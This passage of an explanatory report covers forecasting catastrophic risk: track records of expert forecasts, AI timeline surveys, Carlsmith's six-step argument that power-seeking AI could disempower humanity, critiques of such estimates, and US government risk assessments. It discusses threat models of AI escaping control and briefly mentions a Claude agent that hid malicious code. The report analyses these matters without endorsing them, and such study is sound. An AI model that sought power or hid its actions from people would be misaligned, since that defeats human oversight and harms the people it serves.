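| Years after 1997 | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
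|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear attack happened by 2022, so the experts, who had given lower probabilities, got better scores. Their success over 25 years does not show which group is right about the long run, because the two groups agree over 50 and 100 years. The experts' averages also imply a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year up to 2022 and 0.9% a year over the following 25 years, so they expected the danger to rise after the period for which their forecasts have been tested.

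The experts may not even have been right about the first 25 years. If the true hazard had been 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through without a nuclear attack, so we cannot tell from one run of history whether the experts had good judgement or good luck. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that, as a matter of logic, whenever the best forecasters are more dismissive of a danger than everyone else, they look better until the danger arrives.

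The Brier score makes the problem worse, because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, they score 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks, so that forecasters have as much reason as everyone else to fear underestimating one. Even with this score, no one can grade a forecast of a catastrophe until the period it covers is over.

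### How forecasts about AI have done

A famous early AI forecast was too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they were still far from being able to do so.

Regular surveys began much later. The research project AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect various milestones, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. The main milestone is when unaided machines outperform people at every task. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the researchers' combined estimate for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 or 2060 in the 2022 survey, depending on the analysis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues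 for the research organisation RAND, gives the 2023 estimate as 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2060 estimate from 2022.

ChatGPT came out between those two rounds, so the researchers had a good reason to change their minds. But a question's wording can move the date even further than news does. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, the combined estimate was 2116, which was 69 years later than when it asked about machines outperforming people at every task. Firms might automate slowly, but a gap that large is hard to explain that way. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing the same question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

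Both the value and the precision of a figure like 2047 also depend partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in a newer round in 2024 and summed up the results in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved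 hundreds of other important open problems. Experts surveyed in 2025 were closer but still too slow, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Shorter forecasts show the same tendency. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Four were about AI performance, three on sets of test questions and one on winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the levels AI reached.

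| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes but still thought each less likely than not. The four mistakes are probably not independent, because all the outcomes depend on how fast language models improve. A person who got that wrong would get all four wrong.

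Later rounds of forecasts also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median panel expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the problems soon after the survey closed, though later editions may be harder. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

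Forecasts about AI and other technologies have sometimes been accurate or too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a separate exercise for 2025, whose combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts were much too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

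Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did not beat either of two crude rules, assuming no change and extrapolating the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat simple extrapolation. The crude rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, but assuming no change is much less safe over thirty years.

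### Does short-run accuracy reveal who is right about the long run?

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were close to zero, so the accuracy of its forecasts about AI in 2025 gives governments no reason to favour one view of AI risk in 2100 over another. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers the 2025 exercise, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

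This is weak evidence that no link exists. The tournament's groups of forecasters and experts differed in accuracy by at most 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in skill for anything to correlate with. Accuracy on 38 questions, many about hydrogen or bioweapons, is also a noisy measure of how well someone understands AI.

There is also reason to expect little connection between short-run forecasts and forecasts of the long-run risk. Next year's test scores depend mainly on whether a recent trend continues. The long-run risk depends on what capable systems would do, how fast institutions would adopt them, and whether people could correct mistakes, so two people can agree about the trend and disagree completely about the risk. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, which means checking whether events that forecasters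 rate at 10% happen about a tenth of the time.

### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

Most people who worry about AI are giving a warning, which, unlike a forecast, describes what will happen unless someone acts. If people do act, the predicted harm may never appear, and the warning can look like a mistake.

The best-known success is the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the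 Montreal Protocol of 1987. In simulations that Newman and colleagues published in 2009, uncontrolled CFC use destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

The warning that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer was right about the mechanism, but forecasts of the loss were poor. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual global loss at about 16% in 1979, but at only 2% to 4% by 1984. Official concern was therefore falling just before scientists discovered the ozone hole. No model had predicted the hole, because modellers had left out the chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds that it depends on. The 1984 estimate would have falsely reassured a government that was waiting for the figures to settle.

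Climate scientists have done well at forecasting a more gradual change. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. The number rose to 14 after theLLM-free comparison allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels and other influences that modellers had assumed and those that occurred. The modellers had predicted the physics better than human behaviour. James Hansen's 1988 projection was about 50% too warm, largely because he assumed higher levels of methane and CFCs than actually occurred. CFC levels were lower partly because of the Montreal Protocol.

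In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. But food production grew faster than population, largely because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice, along with fertiliser and irrigation. Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing fast, but he wrongly assumed that this would lead to mass starvation because he didn't account for how farmers, scientists and governments would respond.

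Forecasters who kept to the trend did far better. One of the checkable forecasts in Muehlhauser's review, made in 1980, projected that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Fear of overpopulation also did harm, because it helped to justify the campaign in which the Indian government sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under coercion.

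### How many warnings are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is the most thorough collection of past warnings about hazards. It covers asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs and many others, and in most cases officials ignored good early evidence for decades. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. Like any hand-picked set of cases, however, the collection cannot show how often early warnings come true, because its editors were looking for lessons from hazards that turned out to be real.

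The second volume takes up this objection in a chapter on false alarms, for which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases where critics had said that regulators acted against a danger that did not exist. They judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still inconclusive, or nobody had regulated anything.

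Of 88 alleged overreactions to environmental and health risks, only 4 proved to be false alarms, which is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms in environmental and health regulation. The 88 cases include only warnings that someone called an overreaction, and leave out warnings that officials dismissed and everyone forgot. The figure is therefore not the rate of false alarms among all warnings, though people sometimes read it that way. Finding that rate would require a list of all the serious warnings given in some period, compiled before anyone knew how they turned out, and no such list exists for civilisation-scale dangers.

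Selective memory can make past warnings seem much more accurate than they were. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 50 describe a real danger. If people later remember 80% of the true warnings and 2% of the false ones, they will remember 40 true warnings and 19 false ones. About two-thirds of the warnings they remember will be true, compared with 5% of all the warnings issued.

Memory can also make the record of past warnings look worse than it was. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) found 7 research papers from 1965 to 1979 that pointed to cooling and 44 that pointed to warming. Many people still remember scientists in the 1970s predicting an ice age, because the press gave the cooling story more attention. Successful prevention adds to the same bias, since people have little to remember of a danger they averted.

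Neither side in the AI debate can settle the matter by picking precedents, such as CFCs or *The Population Bomb*, because the overall success rate of long-range forecasts and warnings is unknown.

### What this supports at thirty years

The long-range forecasts that did well, on population, warming and nuclear proliferation, concerned processes that change slowly and that forecasters could describe in some detail. Some of the drivers of AI progress are similar. Sarma and colleagues argue that growth in computing power, the level of investment and the fairly regular improvement of AI systems as developers make them larger all help predict the near future. They do not claim that these trends will last thirty years, and it would be surprising if all of them did. But a government can reasonably plan for a range of outcomes for these quantities, provided the range widens quickly with time and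 allows for errors in both directions. Simon predicted advances far too early and most recent forecasters have predicted them too late, so shifting every estimate by the same number of years would not correct them.

A takeover by AI, or a permanent loss of human control, is a different kind of event, and nothing in the record justifies a confident estimate of its probability at thirty years, whether that estimate is 0.1% or 50%. Superforecasters' low estimates deserve less deference than their reputation suggests, because they earned that reputation on other kinds of question and because a low estimate of a rare catastrophe looks accurate until the catastrophe happens. High estimates may repeat the mistake of Ehrlich, an expert whose plausible argument left out how people would adapt.

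The better warnings included something a government could look for. Molina and Rowland set out a chain of physical steps that other scientists could test one at a time. By the late 1970s those scientists had found chlorine compounds in the upper atmosphere, years before anyone saw the ozone hole. People could also check Ehrlich's argument by tracking food production per person, and within a few years the figures contradicted his forecast. A warning about AI in the 2050s deserves more weight if it includes steps like these and they then occur, even though the final harm and its date remain impossible to forecast with any precision.

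## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Forecasters regularly put a number on the chance that AI will end civilisation, even though there are no past cases to count. They compare AI with other past events, extend a trend, pool expert judgement, or break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Every method is prone to its own kind of error.

### Comparing AI with past events

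To use a base rate, an analyst picks a reference class (a set of similar past cases), counts how often the event happened in it, and adjusts for how the new case differs. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, a variation the business can tolerate.

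For an event that has never happened, the count is zero, but a probability of zero would be reckless. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly probability as equally likely and then updates on each year that passes quietly. After n years without the event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is:

m / (n + m + 1)

For an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years, the answer depends almost entirely on which years the analyst counts.

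| Years counted | Years without an AI catastrophe | Chance in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | about 300,000 | 0.01% |
| Since AI became a research field in 1956 | 70 | 30% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 86% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Counting the whole history of the species ignores that AI is new, and counting from ChatGPT's release leaves so little data that the answer mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

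Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the 2022 tournament, defends reference classes even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

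### Extending a trend

A trend model fits a curve to past values of something measurable and extends it to a level the analyst thinks matters. This works well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often large ones happen, though nobody has seen a large one. Data from nuclear tests help researchers work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture.

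Several AI forecasts start with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. They assume that human-level AI needs about as much, and project when computing power will reach that level. But if estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 1,000, the threshold is uncertain by about ten doublings. The forecast date is then uncertain by about five years if computing power doubles every six months, or twenty years if it doubles every two years.

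The trend can also change speed. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR then reported in November. Even a perfect trend model would predict only when a capability will arrive, not whether people will lose control of the system.

### Asking a group of experts

Structured elicitation is a set of rules for collecting expert judgements so that the loudest or most senior person does not decide the answer. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers, and after a few rounds the organiser usually takes the median. The 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" came from a Delphi study.

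The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts talk to one another. Each expert first studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess, so that they consider the extremes before settling on a figure. The group then discusses the differences, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but doesn't have to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

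These rules reduce some individual errors, but they cannot supply evidence that no one in the group has. If ten experts rely on the same doubtful argument about how AI systems acquire goals, the average of their estimates is little more reliable than any one of them.

For its distant questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. When researchers tried this on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those under ordinary scoring. But as Narayanan and Kapoor explain, the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that seeking the truth is their best way to predict one another. A participant who believes 10% but expects the group to answer 1% will score better by predicting 1%. The tournament's published medians make this worse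 because future participants can start from them, and the estimates might then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Decomposition splits the catastrophe into steps that must all happen. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies these probabilities together. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an Open Philanthropy report on one kind of disaster, in which AI systems escape human control and take power from humanity by 2070.

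1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could gain from power over people (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%). Collections of specialised tools might do the same work more safely.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Ordinary testing might expose most of the bad ones, and companies would fear liability.
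4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). People might respond well enough to smaller accidents to prevent this.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%). A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so there is a long way to go from the fourth step.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

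The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the estimates have a large effect on the product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings it to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 1.8%. Nobody could show that 50% is a better estimate than 40% for a step like disempowerment, so reasonable people could easily reach results that differ by more than a factor of six. Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

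Progress in AI capabilities most directly affects the first two steps. AI has now solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and companies are racing to build agents, so a reader in December 2026 might set both steps at 100%. If the other four stay unchanged, the product rises only to 9.9%. But they might change too, because if capabilities grow very fast, people have less time to learn from early failures, which would make the fourth and fifth steps more likely.

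Splitting up the risk also lets researchers match evidence to particular steps, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) did with claims close to Carlsmith's. An objection can then change one part of the estimate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad disputes the reasoning behind the third and fourth steps. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. He points out that money would help with most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

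Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for use in medical trials to cure cancer faster, and it refused. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an AI system behaves when it works alone, as the Claude agent that hid its malicious code illustrates. That agent's misconduct was still very far from a bid to control humanity. Thorstad shows that the case for extreme power-seeking is incomplete, but not that such behaviour is unlikely. Someone who halved the probabilities of both steps because of this argument would get 1.3%.

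### What superforecasters made of the six steps

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review the argument. The superforecasters first made their forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares their medians with his original figures. Each running product is the probability that all the steps up to that point happen.

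| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

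The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology, and the product of their probabilities for the first three steps was twice his. They were less worried about what would happen once dangerous systems existed. The main disagreement was over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely as they did. Sceptics in the 2023 debate about AI risk had similarly expected society to notice dangers in time to react.

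The gap at the last step is partly about values. Whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to take permanent control from people depends on what the AI systems would do with the future and on how much human control matters in itself. Skill at forecasting elections does not help much with that question, which Carlsmith gives as one reason for not deferring to the group. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but the written reviews did not change his mind much.

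The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave for the six-step catastrophe by 2070. The two questions differ in other ways, but the longer horizon again raises the estimate.

People disagree about how hard superforecasters have thought about such questions. In a comment on Carlsmith's article, a participant in the 2022 tournament recalled barely any arguing in their group and thought that outsiders overrate the effort behind the figures.

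### Too many steps and too few routes

When asked for the overall probability, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Some of that difference arises because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. But splitting a risk into many steps can also lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to the risk.

People hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. If an event requires ten steps and each is given a 90% chance, multiplying them gives 35%, and twenty steps give 12%, so a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. Each of three bad steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step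 has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three happen is 36.5%, because once one bad step has happened, AI is probably hard to control and the others become more likely.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by repeating his estimate with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he was already used to his six numbers. He also points out that some events do need many things to happen, and that a short list of steps can hide how many.

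A chain of steps also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. The estimate doesn't cover all existential risk from AI, because it excludes disasters in which people use AI to seize power.

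Nate Soares makes both criticisms in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. He used three broad steps and got 77%, which he thought was a bit low. As he acknowledges, most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his 77% comes from real disagreement about AI, so the six-step format does not explain all of it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, filled in the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, though he later thought it should be nearer 4%. Using the same format may have helped bring his estimate close to Carlsmith's.

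Listing separate routes to catastrophe has the opposite bias, making the estimate too high. A forecaster who thinks of ten independent ways for AI to destroy civilisation, and gives each a 2% chance because zero seems rash, ends up with a total of about 18%. The best available precaution is to estimate the total directly as well as by steps and by routes, and then to explain any large difference between the results.

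### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise. They argue that the results are too unreliable for governments to use:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a bare probability does not provide one.
2. No past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to supply a base rate.
3. No reliable theory allows anyone to deduce the probability, as physics helps to do for asteroids.
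4. What remains is personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.
5. Track records cannot show whose judgement to trust.
6. The published estimates are probably too high.
7. The numbers can do great harm. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

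They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

The problems with reference classes and trend models support the points about base rates and theory, but the lack of a theory undermines very low estimates as much as high ones. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.001%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the model's figure. No one understands AI well enough to rule out such a mistake.

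The argument that a track record cannot reveal exaggerated estimates of small risks is partly wrong, because it depends on how many of the forecasts concern rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score. So many are needed because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. On a test made up entirely of rare events, the exaggeration would soon show. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. The conclusion still holds for AI, because nobody can assemble 300 independent events that resemble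 an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown that the estimates are too high. They suggest that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, that giving a high estimate has become a way to signal membership among people who work on AI safety, and that forecasters overlap with communities worried about existential risk. Carlsmith says much the same about his own friends and colleagues. Yet the superforecasters, who supposedly lean towards worry, gave a median of 0.38%, and forecasters in that tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think that whoever proposes a restriction must prove the case for it. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a policy, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

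Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules lead unsure forecasters to report a number from the upper part of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% would score best by reporting about 5%, the average. They think the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief, but the average is the right number for weighing expected harm.

### Why a government cannot avoid a judgement

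A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Carlsmith puts it this way: people who care about the future and try to influence it will often be making "bets" about it, with or without a forecast. A simple calculation can reveal roughly what the bet is. Leaving aside how to value harm that comes later, a measure pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is higher than:

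cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. It breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.1%. Ministers who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the probability were lower than that, or the measure less effective. They might also reject it because it infringes people's rights, so we can't always infer a probability from their decision.

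Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on an uncertain prediction when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader also thought that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

An honest estimate can be a range. Some philosophers and statisticians go further and hold that, when evidence is thin, the most accurate description of a belief is a set of probabilities with no single best value. For example, the range for an AI catastrophe by 2100 could run from about 2% to 12%, the 2022 medians from superforecasters and AI experts. The $10 billion measure is worth its cost at both ends. If it cost $1 trillion, it would break even at 10%, so it would be justified at the experts' median but not at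 the superforecasters'. The range therefore settles some choices and leaves others open, and methods for deciding without agreed probabilities become useful for the open ones. The choice of range also needs a defence, because a range that extends to zero can never justify any expense.

Another reader of the essay raised a harder problem. Evaluating a policy requires an estimate of how much it would change the risk, which a probability of doom alone does not provide. For climate change, analysts can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. In the calculation above, the assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk is as speculative as the probability itself.

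The strongest objection to these estimates is therefore that none is reliable enough to justify a costly restriction on its own. Officials who rely on one owe the public the reasoning behind it. The estimates can still help policymakers see which step of the reasoning two people disagree about, and distinguish measures that make sense across most of the credible range from those that make sense only if the estimate is high.

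### How the US government handled the question

Congress asked for such estimates in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. An earlier version of the bill gave the work to the President and a committee of agencies. The final law, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must report on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year of 23 December 2022 and every ten years after that. The law counts only human extinction as existential risk. It requires expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, and separate estimates for each threat where these are "reasonably feasible and credible".

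RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), carried out for the department, covered six threats. For natural hazards it gave return periods, the average time between events. The cumulative-risk formula converts a return period into the chance of at least one event in 30 years.

| Event | Return period | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of about 30 metres, able to devastate a city | 100 years | 26% |
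| Asteroid of about 300 metres, able to devastate a country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid of about 3 kilometres, causing global devastation | 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano eruption | 15,000 years | 0.2% |

For nuclear war, they reported only that published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Governments still make nuclear policy, so wide disagreement about a danger's probability does not by itself make the danger unmanageable. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts cannot agree on the right models, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

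Willis and colleagues explained, in a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities," that evidence is sparse for many of the threats and that AI is entirely new. They doubted that even structured elicitation would help with a risk so poorly understood. They expected to have low confidence in any estimate for the foreseeable future, but warned elsewhere that low confidence is not the same as low probability. They also thought that ranking asteroids, pandemics and AI by probability would hide more than it revealed, because the underlying processes have so little in common. Instead, they described how each danger might unfold, how good the evidence is for each part of that account, and where people could intervene.

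They do not quite follow that warning when they discuss the timing of AI risk. They call the likelihood of an AI takeover over a period such as 100 years unknowable, but add that there is "no compelling evidence" that one could occur in the next 30. An official could easily read this as a forecast that no takeover will happen before 2054. The supporting note cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models gain abilities suddenly, neither of which could establish what AI will be able to do by then. The same chapter reports surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 2% to 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome. Willis and colleagues cite these surveys to show opinion in the field and as a reason for more research.

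The lack of a probability had practical effects. For the other five threats, their overview of possible measures included ways to improve response and recovery, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war. For AI, that entry was "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain, but they listed measures to prevent an AI catastrophe, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. More generally, they advised governments to plan for the risks with adequate evidence and to fund research on the others.

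Besides an assessment, the Act requires the department to add an annex to federal emergency plans on how to keep civilians alive and supplied in a catastrophe. FEMA must test that strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and a report to Congress is due within another year. But the law sets no deadline for the annex, so the later deadlines may never take effect. As of December 2026 there is no clear public record of the annex or the exercise, though the work may have gone ahead without publicity.

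GAO, the audit office of Congress, put FEMA's workforce and capacity on its list of high-risk areas in February 2025, and staff have since left through voluntary reduction programmes. A shutdown of the homeland security department then delayed a report on FEMA's future, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Shutdown Puts High-Profile Report on FEMA in Limbo* (2026). After the report appeared in May, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) told its partners to expect federal help "only for truly significant events".

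The next assessment under the Act is not due until December 2033. Unless the department updates the 2024 assessment of AI sooner, Congress will have to rely on it until then, while leading forecasters revise their AI timelines every few months.

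## What the next ten or twenty years can reveal

If seven more years pass without an AI catastrophe before the next assessment under the Act is due, officials may conclude that the people who warned of a long-run danger were wrong. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what those people expected to see in the meantime.

### How much a quiet decade would prove

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. It compares how likely the observation would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that AI poses a serious long-run risk, and calls a decade quiet if no sign of the danger appears. If there is no such risk, a quiet decade has a 95% chance, which leaves 5% for false alarms. If the risk is real but would still leave the decade quiet 80% of the time, the analyst's belief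 after a quiet decade should be:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6%

Ten years of calm would barely change the analyst's estimate of the probability that the risk is real. But if a calm decade had only a 20% chance of occurring when the risk is real, the estimate would fall to 2.3%.

| Chance of a quiet decade if the risk is real | Belief after one quiet decade | After two quiet decades | After a decade with a visible sign |
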